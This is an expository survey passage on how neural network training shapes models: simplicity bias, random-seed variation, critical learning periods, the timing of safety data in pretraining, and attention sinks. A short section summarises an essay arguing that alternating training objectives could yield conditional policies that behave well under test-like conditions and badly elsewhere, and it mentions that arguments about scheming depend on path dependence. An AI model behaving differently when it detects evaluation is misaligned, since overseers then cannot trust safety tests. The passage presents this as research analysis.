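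The order in which models acquire skills seems too consistent to be mainly due to chance, but the consistency depends on how one defines acquisition. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as acquired once a model reached a fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They point out that a weak model can reach such a threshold early without being any good at the task. The high correlations are therefore evidence about when a skill becomes reliable, and weaker evidence about when a model begins to learn it.

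The evidence that skills build on one another is weaker. In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, a chained task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. But chained tasks would tend to appear later even if learning the parts did not help the model learn the chain. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, gets both right only 72% of the time and misses the threshold. To show that a chained skill depends on its parts, researchers would have to keep a model from learning one part and see whether the chained skill was delayed by more than these combined error rates predict.

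### How an early feature shuts out a later one

The two-input model with squared weights is a small example. Either input alone could have fitted the training example, but from a tiny start w₂ ended near 2.5 and w₁ near 0. Up to a constant factor, the two weights grow at the rates

w₁(5 − w₁ − 2w₂) and 2w₂(5 − w₁ − 2w₂).

Both rates contain the same remaining error, 5 − w₁ − 2w₂. Without the second input, w₁ would have reached 5. Instead, w₁ stops near 0 because w₂ has already removed the error that made w₁ grow.

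With the logistic loss, the gradient never reaches zero, but for an example with a score of 5 it is only about 1.3% of its value at a score of zero.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that this kind of exclusion can be nearly total. They built datasets in which each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to predict the label. One feature was simple, with positive examples on one side of a threshold and negative ones on the other. The other 49 were complex, with positive and negative examples alternating in five bands. To find out which features a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled one group of features among the examples, which broke its link to the label, and left the rest alone. They then measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1.0 is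 perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Shuffling the simple feature reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all 49 complex ones left it at 1.0. The networks' confidence did not change either, even when every complex feature contradicted the simple one. The result held with 249 complex features and for several architectures and optimizers. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks reached 100% accuracy on the others with the same number of examples, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

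In another test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked with a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

A boundary that used all the features would have a larger margin, meaning it would stay farther from the training examples. Gradient descent on a linear model eventually finds the boundary with the largest margin, but these nonlinear networks did not find it. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that in some two-layer networks, simplicity bias can become extreme as the loss approaches zero. It suggests that training to a very low loss may make a network harder to fine-tune for new tasks, but this is still a hypothesis.

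Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature unreliable, so that it could predict only 95% of labels while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples, although a complex feature would have let them score 100%. The bias towards simple features is therefore not limited to choices between equally good rules. The networks classified between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples correctly, more than the simple feature alone allows, so they had probably memorised most of the exceptions. Memorising them would have removed the remaining training error as effectively as learning a complex feature.

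The researchers designed these artificial datasets to separate simple features from complex ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found a milder form of the bias on real photographs, where networks depended on only a few combinations of the inputs.

### Features that a network uses but barely shows

Exclusion depends on features competing to predict the same output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. In their basic experiment, a network received 32 binary inputs and had to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1). It learned both perfectly. The two features were equally useful for the objective, and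 the last step from the network's internal activity to the answer was of the same kind for both.

However, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in activity in the last layer before the output, while the hard feature explained only about 5%. Variance grows with the square of a signal's size, so the easy feature's signal was about three times as large. Its share of the variation kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

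Learning order caused part of the difference, since training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a complex feature can be computed in several ways, and a network can spread the computation over several intermediate patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues both trained the hard feature first and counted all activity related to its inputs, the gap disappeared. Rare features also accounted for less activity than common ones, and in transformers, features that came later in the output accounted for less than earlier ones.

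The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Some ResNets (image networks with shortcut connections between layers) represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster. Some networks trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units, ended up slightly biased towards the hard feature.

These differences can mislead researchers who study a network's internal activity. A common first step is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most. In the basic experiment, a plot of the top two directions showed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature, with no sign of the hard one. Another method compares networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activity in each. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked much like one trained only on the easy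 feature and very unlike one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on hard features could even look less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy ones.

Intervening on the activity gave a more accurate picture. By shifting it along the direction associated with one feature, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other. This took a much smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one. A weak internal signal can therefore matter as much to behaviour as a strong one, and researchers who look only for the largest signals may miss it.

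### Structure that appears and fades

Some internal structure disappears again if training continues. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input named a shade of colour and a variant of a shape. The correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle" or "blue star". The loss treats all wrong labels alike, so it doesn't reflect that a red circle is more like a red square than like a blue star.

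After 30 passes through the data, the largest model's internal representations were nonetheless closer together for inputs that shared a colour or a shape. By 10,000 passes this pattern had weakened, and the representations had moved towards having all eight labels equally far apart. Larger models developed the early structure more clearly and lost more of it. Results were similar for two more complicated artificial languages, although narrow models kept more of the structure in the one with nested phrases.

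A much simpler model without attention went through the same two phases. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, its first training step moves the representations towards the similarities in the input, while its best solution spaces the labels equally. The early structure is therefore a by-product of how training proceeds, and whether the finished model has it depends partly on when training stops.

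This may not happen in large language models. The small transformers saw the same examples thousands of times, whereas developers usually train language models on mostly fresh text. Zhao and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### When simplicity helps and when it yields shortcuts

A preference for simple features helps when those features stay reliable after training. It also delays the memorising of individual examples until a network has learned the general patterns. But it produces a shortcut when a simple feature matches the intended one in training and not in use. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling swans from bears, where colour is nearly always enough, but a network that relies on it would mistake a polar bear for a swan.

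More data sometimes corrects a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, made up of a rule and a list of corrections to its errors. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a simple one. If the simple rule is wrong for 5% of examples, its corrections take about 0.29 bits per example, so the complex rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 3,500 examples. As with free energy, more data helps only if the complex rule is more accurate on the training data.

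On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the order this account predicts. Shah's networks, however, kept using a feature that was 95% reliable even though they had enough examples to learn a perfect one. The account describes an ideal learner, and gradient descent can do worse when a network has already memorised the exceptions. Adding a few exceptions to the training set, such as polar bears, may therefore not be enough to make a network switch to a more reliable feature.

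Training several networks independently doesn't solve the problem either, because in Shah and colleagues' experiments they all relied on the same simple feature. Morwani and colleagues had more success by training a second network on features that the first had not used. Combining the two networks made predictions significantly more robust to random noise in the images. The method can uncover a second rule that fits the data, but it cannot show which rule the developers intended.

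## Random seeds, data order and path dependence

Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the same simple feature in every training run. In other experiments, networks with the same data, architecture and optimizer learned different rules purely by chance. If networks with equally good scores differ in a trait, the training objective can't explain the difference.

### What path dependence means

Path dependence is the degree to which a trained model's behaviour depends on the details and order of its training. AI safety researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger describe its extremes in their 2022 essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. When path dependence is high, the result depends on which internal mechanisms a network happens to learn first, because those mechanisms last until the end of training. When it is low, later training replaces early mechanisms, and every run produces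 much the same result.

A single weight w is enough to show when training is path dependent. If the loss is w², gradient descent with small steps ends at 0 from any starting point, and an accidental push along the way has no lasting effect. If the loss is (w² − 1)², it has two perfect solutions, −1 and 1. Training that starts at −0.1 ends at −1. A push of 0.2 at the start moves the weight to 0.1, and training then ends at 1. The same push after the weight has reached −1 only moves it to −0.8, and training returns it to −1.

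The starting weights, the order of the data or an earlier stage of training can push a model toward one outcome rather than another. The random seed usually fixes the first two. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated their effects by training small language models five times in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the standard deviation with both varying would have been about 0.0105. Five runs allow only rough estimates, but either source alone seems enough to produce most of the variation.

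If path dependence is high, a test halfway through training predicts the finished model better, but two companies that follow nearly the same recipe may get different systems. Some arguments about scheming also depend on how high path dependence is. Hebbar and Hubinger take no position on whether it is closer to high or low. A reader replied that the answer probably differs between training processes, and later evidence supports this.

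### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and in the order of the training examples. On new sentences from the same source as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

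The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The worst copies behaved as if a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. This was almost impossible to predict from their scores on familiar sentences.

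In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for the same split in the weights. They averaged the weights of two fine-tuned models in varying proportions and measured the loss at each point between them. If the loss stays low throughout, the two models lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. In the one-weight example, the point halfway between −1 and 1 has a loss of 1, so the two solutions lie in different basins.

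Models that relied on word overlap were mostly connected to one another, as were the models that handled syntax better, but the loss rose between the two groups. A model's basin predicted its score on the syntax test much better than the flatness of its minimum did. In a related task, recognising paraphrases, some models near the edge of the word-overlap basin moved into the other basin as training went on. Those near the centre became more firmly settled, so longer training would probably not have moved them out.

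Two networks can be separated by a barrier and still behave the same way. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections doesn't change the function a network computes, but averaging the old and new weights can ruin performance. The evidence for a difference here is that the networks' behaviour matched their basins. Scores on familiar sentences also differed somewhat between the basins, so the training objective may have slightly favoured one of them.

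### How much newer models vary

Researchers have since repeated pretraining with different seeds on models newer than BERT. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the largest models, where loss spiked during training and accuracy then fell.

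The models agreed much less on individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small can't answer many of the questions. Gender-bias scores also varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests.

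Test noise is a serious problem in this kind of research, because two equally good models will score differently on any finite set of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated how much of the spread in scores between runs would remain with an unlimited test set, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The standard deviation fell from 0.80 points to 0.21 for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one. Real differences between runs therefore made up about 7% of the variance for the smaller model and 86% for the larger.

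Studies of larger models also find real variation, although few groups can afford many runs.

- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights from eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when every model received the same data in the same order, while the models' average ability to predict text was fairly stable.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a first stage of training on artificial bracket sequences helps models with three billion weights. With three seeds, the effect on every category of practical task kept its direction. The effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the ordinary models differed among themselves by 1.6.
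- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds. Scores varied between runs by about twice the ±3.4 points of uncertainty that come from having only 1,000 test questions.

Narrower traits can vary even more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured human-like cognitive biases in language models fine-tuned with three random seeds. Some biases were consistent, but others almost vanished with one seed and were strong with another. Averaging over the seeds recovered a stable tendency that the models shared but chance had obscured. A developer who tests only one fine-tuned model for such a bias therefore learns little about whether the training recipe tends to produce it.

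### Skills that some runs learn and others miss

An average across seeds can also be unlike any individual model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error instead of marking answers right or wrong.

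The share of successful runs rose with model size, mostly gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump, because the run at one size failed and the run at the next size succeeded. This may explain why some abilities seem to appear abruptly as language models grow.

Zhao and colleagues then reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, to random weights. They retrained 80 copies of the altered half-billion-weight version on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never relearned the answer format, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of a version three times as large relearned the format. This experiment is closer to practice than training models to add long numbers, but it mainly tests whether models relearn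 a format, and the researchers had deliberately damaged the models first.

### Early damage and later repair

Kittens that cannot see through one eye in their first months never gain normal vision in it, though the same deprivation does little harm to an adult cat. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) reports a similar effect in image classifiers. The researchers trained the classifiers on blurred images, then for another 160 passes through the data on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. When they blurred the images for a fixed number of passes, the blur did the most harm early in training and almost none later.

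The lasting harm depended on the kind of damage. Networks recovered fully from a period of training on upside-down images. Pure noise did less lasting harm than blur, apparently because a network learns from blurred images that there is no fine detail, but learns nothing about images from noise. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks without any nonlinear units, with stronger effects in deeper networks. This is consistent with an early feature removing the error that a later one would have learned from.

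Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could undo the damage. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, replicated the effect but almost closed the gap by resetting the step size. The step size in these experiments shrinks by 3% with each pass, so after 100 passes on blurred images, training on sharp images begins with steps only 5% as large as at the start. In the one-weight example, similarly, only a large push can carry the weight out of its valley.

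Shrinking steps can't be the whole cause, since Achille and colleagues also saw critical periods with a constant step size. But calling the effect permanent was too strong. The remedy worked less well when Pawlak had damaged the images of only a few classes, and the resulting harm was also harder to notice because overall accuracy stayed high.

### Traces of training order

Language models seem to develop the same way when developers reorder their training data. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with several others, such as sorting texts by how common their words are or by how early children learn those words. All the models went through the same broad phases of training but spent different amounts of time in each.

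The order of training data can still leave a trace inside the model. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on facts about 16,000 famous people in six successive batches, replacing each name with a made-up alias. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell whether an alias came from the first batch or the last. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, even for aliases that were not in its own training data. Repeating an old batch at the end moved its aliases to the "most recent" position, so the trace mainly reflects when the model was last trained on an alias.

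The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six batches shuffled together. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63% but stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. The objective did not favour keeping the trace, and perhaps did not favour removing it either. The trace resembles the difference between the two weights in the network (w₁ + w₂)x, which training never changes. With extra fine-tuning, the model could report the batch of an unfamiliar alias with about 80% accuracy. It is unknown whether models use this information without such training.

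### When safety data arrives

If the timing of data affects how safely a model behaves, developers can use it to make models safer. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful texts from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the pretrained models were safest when the additions began at 20% or 60%. Adding them from the start worked best with a generation method that discards continuations the model itself flags as harmful.

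Starting earlier also meant more safety data in total, though models that saw more were not consistently safer. The reported error bars come from generating answers repeatedly with the same models, so they don't measure how much the results would differ with a second pretraining run.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. Before any further training, the models changed most when these documents came late in pretraining. After fine-tuning, a model that had seen them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action in 13.2% of test scenarios. A model that had seen about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of pretraining, did so in 15.2%. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so this two-point gap could be chance, but adding the documents late clearly produced much of the effect.

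Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran the most careful test of timing in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a partly trained model with a billion weights and continued its pretraining on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After the same supervised fine-tuning, both versions refused harmful requests about equally often and had similar abilities.

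The two versions responded differently to later training. Training on AI-generated preferences between answers, with no focus on safety, reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32 percentage points in the web version and 24 in the safety version. Reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors also reduced refusals, by 17 points in one version and 6 in the other, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. Refusal was not part of the reward, so the loss was a by-product, and its size depended on an earlier stage of training.

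Lu and colleagues also trained two versions on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points each version's refusal rate fell during preference training, averaged over three seeds.

| Set of harmful requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 34.8 | 50.7 |

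This is consistent with Sam and colleagues' finding that it helps to introduce safety data before the end of pretraining. Once introduced, their safety data continued until pretraining ended, so it was always among the last data the model trained on.

The safety version also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general habit of refusing rather than better judgement. When the model had already trained on four trillion tokens, the same 500 million tokens preserved only about half a point of refusal, compared with nine points after 49 billion. If the effect depends on the share of training, the comparable amount for the four-trillion-token model would be about 40 billion tokens, which Lu and colleagues did not try.

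### Alternating objectives

Developers often switch between objectives, for example between imitating good answers and earning reward. The 2026 essay *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that switching between objectives can have a different result from mixing them together.

Suppose one objective pulls a weight towards 1 and another pulls it towards −1, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. If the two objectives are mixed equally, the weight settles at 0. Alternating after every step keeps it within about 0.05 of 0. Alternating after every 50 steps makes it swing between about 0.99 and −0.99, so the model's behaviour depends on when training stops. The essay calls such swings "strategy churn" and predicts them when objectives conflict and the model can't detect which one applies.

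If the model can tell which objective applies, it may learn a "conditional policy" that behaves differently under each one. That would make safety tests less reliable, because the model could behave well in situations that resemble one kind of training and badly elsewhere. If the objectives call for similar skills, the model will probably become a "generalist" that handles them all the same way, according to the essay.

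A model that finishes training on one objective before starting another can still learn when to use each behaviour, although a commenter objected that it never has a reason to. Suppose the output is b + vc, where b and v are weights that start at 0, and c is a signal equal to 1 under the first objective and −1 under the second. Training towards an output of 1 gives b = v = 0.5. Training towards −1 then gives b = 0 and v = 1, which produces the right output under both objectives. But if the signal is only 0.1 and −0.1, the second phase undoes the first, and the output under the first objective ends near −0.94. The objection is therefore stronger when the situations are hard to tell apart.

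For large language models, all this remains theoretical. The same commenter described a small experiment with transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples, while the set of rules in training kept changing. Some transformers learned a general method, and others kept memorising the latest set. They were more likely to memorise when the set changed more slowly, which is consistent with the one-weight example. The experiment did not produce conditional policies.

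### What recurs from run to run

There is also good evidence that separate runs converge. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared models of three architectures, with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions of individual words: how common the word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. The models also went through the same phases during training. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found that most grammatical patterns developed similarly across three seeds, and that the exceptions tended to be patterns the models had not learned well.

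Convergence can reverse partway through training, however. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probability distributions of *PolyPythias* models. The models first became more alike as they all learned how common each token is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 they grew apart as they began to use context, even though all of them were improving. Afterwards the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Agreement was highest on common words and function words such as "the", and lowest on rare words.

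Fehlauer and colleagues mention a stronger claim by Huh and colleagues (2024), that models will converge on the same internal representation of the world whatever kind of data they are trained on. The results from Fehlauer's team don't settle this, because they cover only text models with up to 410 million weights.

How similar two models look also depends on the measure. Many studies correlate the models' predictions, but Fehlauer and colleagues point out that this can understate or overstate similarity. Two untrained models give every token nearly the same probability, but the tiny random variations in those probabilities are uncorrelated between the models. Two models that rank tokens identically can correlate almost perfectly even if one is far more confident. Comparisons of internal activity can also mislead. Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features can dominate these comparisons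 and hide whether a network has learned a hard one. Van der Wal and colleagues found that classifiers could extract about the same amount of grammatical information from models with different seeds, but two models can hold the same information in different forms.

Overall accuracy, predictions of common words and the broad order of learning are mostly the same across training runs. Answers to individual questions, the rule a model applies when its training data fit more than one, and skills that a model is only just large enough to learn are much less predictable. In Lu and colleagues' results, a model's response to later training also varied, more with the model's history than with its seed. A trait that recurs across runs may still be a by-product, because separate runs can share the same inductive bias.

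## Internal features produced by the architecture

Some internal features appear in nearly every large transformer, whatever its random seed. Many attention heads put much of their attention on the first token of a text, even when that token carries no useful information. Researchers call this an attention sink. The same token often has massive activations, which are a few internal values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Both cause practical problems because extreme values make it hard to store a model's numbers at low precision. Neither is part of the training objective, which leaves open whether the architecture produces them or whether they help to lower the loss.

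### Why attention has to go somewhere

An attention head lets each token collect information from the tokens before it. The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each available token, which gives each one a score x. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weightᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ).

The head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' values (the information they supply). The weights always add up to 100%, even when no token matches well. Scores of −1, −2 and −3 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of 9, 8 and 7.

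Softmax makes an attention head distribute all its attention, even when the head isn't useful. Barbero and colleagues (2025) found a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise puts its attention on the first token. Tokens that absorb attention in this way, called sink tokens, usually have very small value vectors, so the head then adds almost nothing. For the first token to receive 99% of the attention among 1,000 others with equal scores, its score must be about 11.5 higher than theirs.

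Attention sinks are very common. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that in widely used language models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. In BERT, the sinks are separator markers and full stops, and in image models they are patches of background.

### From extreme values to sinks

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations form and how they lead to sinks. One of the models studied, Llama 2 7B, has 64 blocks that alternate between attention and feed-forward. The feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream.

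The extreme values first appear in block 4, a feed-forward block. In a few channels (single entries of a token's vector), its output is roughly λ(s·h)², where h is the block's input, s a fixed direction and λ a large number. An input that lies along s therefore produces a huge output. The first token reliably produces one because it can attend only to itself, so attention changes it in the same way in every text. In all seven models tested, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position but rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

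The residual stream then carries the extreme values through the network. Later blocks only add to the stream, and their contributions in these channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

Before each block reads the stream, a normalization step rescales each token's vector h to the standard length √d, giving √d · h/‖h‖, where d is the number of entries. For example, two tokens with the vectors (1000, 2, −1, 3) and (1000, −5, 4, 1) become about (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) and (2, −0.010, 0.008, 0.002). The large entry makes the normalized vectors nearly identical. The first token of a text therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and a head can learn queries that match this key whenever no other key matches.

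Near the end of the network, block 62 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which cancels the massive activations before the model makes its prediction.

### Removing one without the other

To isolate causes, Sun and colleagues trained models with seven billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time. They measured perplexity and the sink ratio. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads that put a large part of their attention on the first token.

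| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, the same for all inputs | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
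| No weight decay (a steady pull of weights towards zero) | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

Changing the normalization removed most of the massive activations but kept the attention sinks, so sinks can form without massive activations. The model with the bounded function still used the first token as its sink, but through some other mechanism. Excluding early positions from the loss produced far fewer sinks but made the activations ten times as large.

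A gate multiplies a head's output by a number that can be close to zero, so it can switch the head off. When the gate depended on the current token, both phenomena nearly vanished. When the gate was the same for all inputs, it could not switch a head off for only some tokens, and most of the sinks remained. This comparison is the best evidence that sinks substitute for an off switch.

The result for early positions suggests a more specific use for the sink. Sun and colleagues observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and they propose that the sink lets these heads ignore distant text. They conclude that either phenomenon can be removed without harming language modelling. The perplexities support this, but they were measured on randomly sampled web sentences, so they provide little evidence about long documents.

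### Why the activations grow so large

If normalization removes the size of a vector before each block reads it, why should training produce such large ones? Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in the gradients. For one head, the gradient for the value vₛ of token s is

∇vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ,

where aₜₛ is the attention that token t pays to s, and gₜ is the gradient at t's output. If a thousand later tokens each give the first token half their attention, half of each of their gradients flows back to it. In the models that Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Normalization weakens gradients on their way back roughly in proportion to the size of the vector, so a massive activation damps this concentration.

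One experiment trained a model with 300 million weights and a standard forward computation. It changed only the gradients, weakening those that flow back through small values, such as those of sink tokens. The sinks remained, but the massive activations shrank sharply. Because the architecture and the written objective were the same as in the ordinary model, they cannot explain massive activations without the update rule.

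The account does not yet explain how damping would favour large activations. Gradient descent lowers the current loss, whether or not later updates become steadier, so the effect would have to be indirect. Perhaps large gradients keep disturbing the weights until something damps those gradients, much as noise moves weights towards flatter parts of a loss valley. Sun and colleagues' result for early positions is also hard to explain, because sinks became rarer while activations grew tenfold. It would fit only if the remaining sinks received unusually strong gradients.

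### A proof that some tasks require a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax model needs an attention sink for one kind of task. In this task, each sequence starts with a fixed marker that carries no content, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

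If a one-layer model gives noticeable attention to an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero, its output includes that token's value, so the value must be almost zero. But at the trigger, the model uses the same value to compute the average, so the value must carry the token's content. It cannot do both, so away from the trigger nearly all the attention must go to the marker. The result for models with several layers is weaker, guaranteeing only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

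The proof depends on the attention weights adding up to one. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that replaces softmax with ReLU, which can give every token a weight of zero. This model solves the task perfectly without attending to the marker. Small trained models behaved as the theorems predict.

Some attention heads in real models do something similar to this task. Besides the apostrophe head, Guo and colleagues (2024) described a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. However, the theorems cover only networks made of plain attention layers, and Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in models with gated attention.

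### Softpick and its cost

If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, a different rule should remove them. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced softmax with

weightᵢ = max(e^(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|.

Any token with a negative score gets a weight of exactly zero. If the scores are −1, −2 and −3, every weight is zero, so the head outputs zero. Negative scores still count in the denominator, which lets gradients reach tokens that currently have no weight.

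Zuhri and colleagues trained models of two sizes with each function. The first row of the table counts heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average.

| Measure | Softmax, 340M | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a sink | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
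| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 60.4% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 23.9 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 17.9 |

Softpick also reduced the largest activation in the smaller model from 240 to 45. It barely reduced performance at that size, but a model with 1.8 billion weights did clearly worse on every test when it used softpick.

Zuhri and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that irrelevant tokens take attention away from relevant ones. Suppose one token has a score of 3 and a thousand others have −5. Softmax gives the relevant token 75% of the attention, but Softpick gives it only 2%, because each irrelevant token adds almost 1 to the denominator. Lowering the irrelevant tokens' scores further would solve the problem under softmax but not under Softpick. The other possible cause is dead heads, which output almost nothing for nearly every token. At the end of training,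 they made up 21% of heads in the larger model and 9% in the smaller one. Both shares were still falling, so longer training might narrow the gap.

In *Underscoring the Problem*, Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026) tried to repair the formula. Leaving negative scores out of the denominator would end the dilution, but models built this way did not learn. Random starting weights leave some tokens with no positive scores or only tiny ones, so the denominator is close to zero and the gradients exceed 10¹². A variant that kept Softpick's weights but ignored the negative scores when computing part of the gradient trained normally and had slightly fewer dead heads.

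Sood and colleagues tested whether their Softpick models could find a number hidden in about 1,000 tokens of text. The model with 130 million weights found it 99.8% of the time, while the one with 230 million never did. They consider this consistent with dilution, but Zuhri and colleagues' larger model, with 340 million weights, found such numbers 94% of the time in texts of 890 tokens. The failure may therefore be due to one training run rather than to model size.

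Softpick's poor results at 1.8 billion weights more likely come from its formula than from the absence of sinks. Sun and colleagues' gated model was about four times as large, had few sinks and matched the ordinary model's perplexity, so Softpick's results do not show that large models need sinks.

### Forced by the design, useful given the design, useful in itself

People who call attention sinks "necessary" or "an artifact" may be making any of three claims. A design forces a feature if every network of that design has it, whatever it has learned. A feature is useful given the design if networks of that design would have a higher loss without it, and useful in itself if networks of other designs would also do worse without it.

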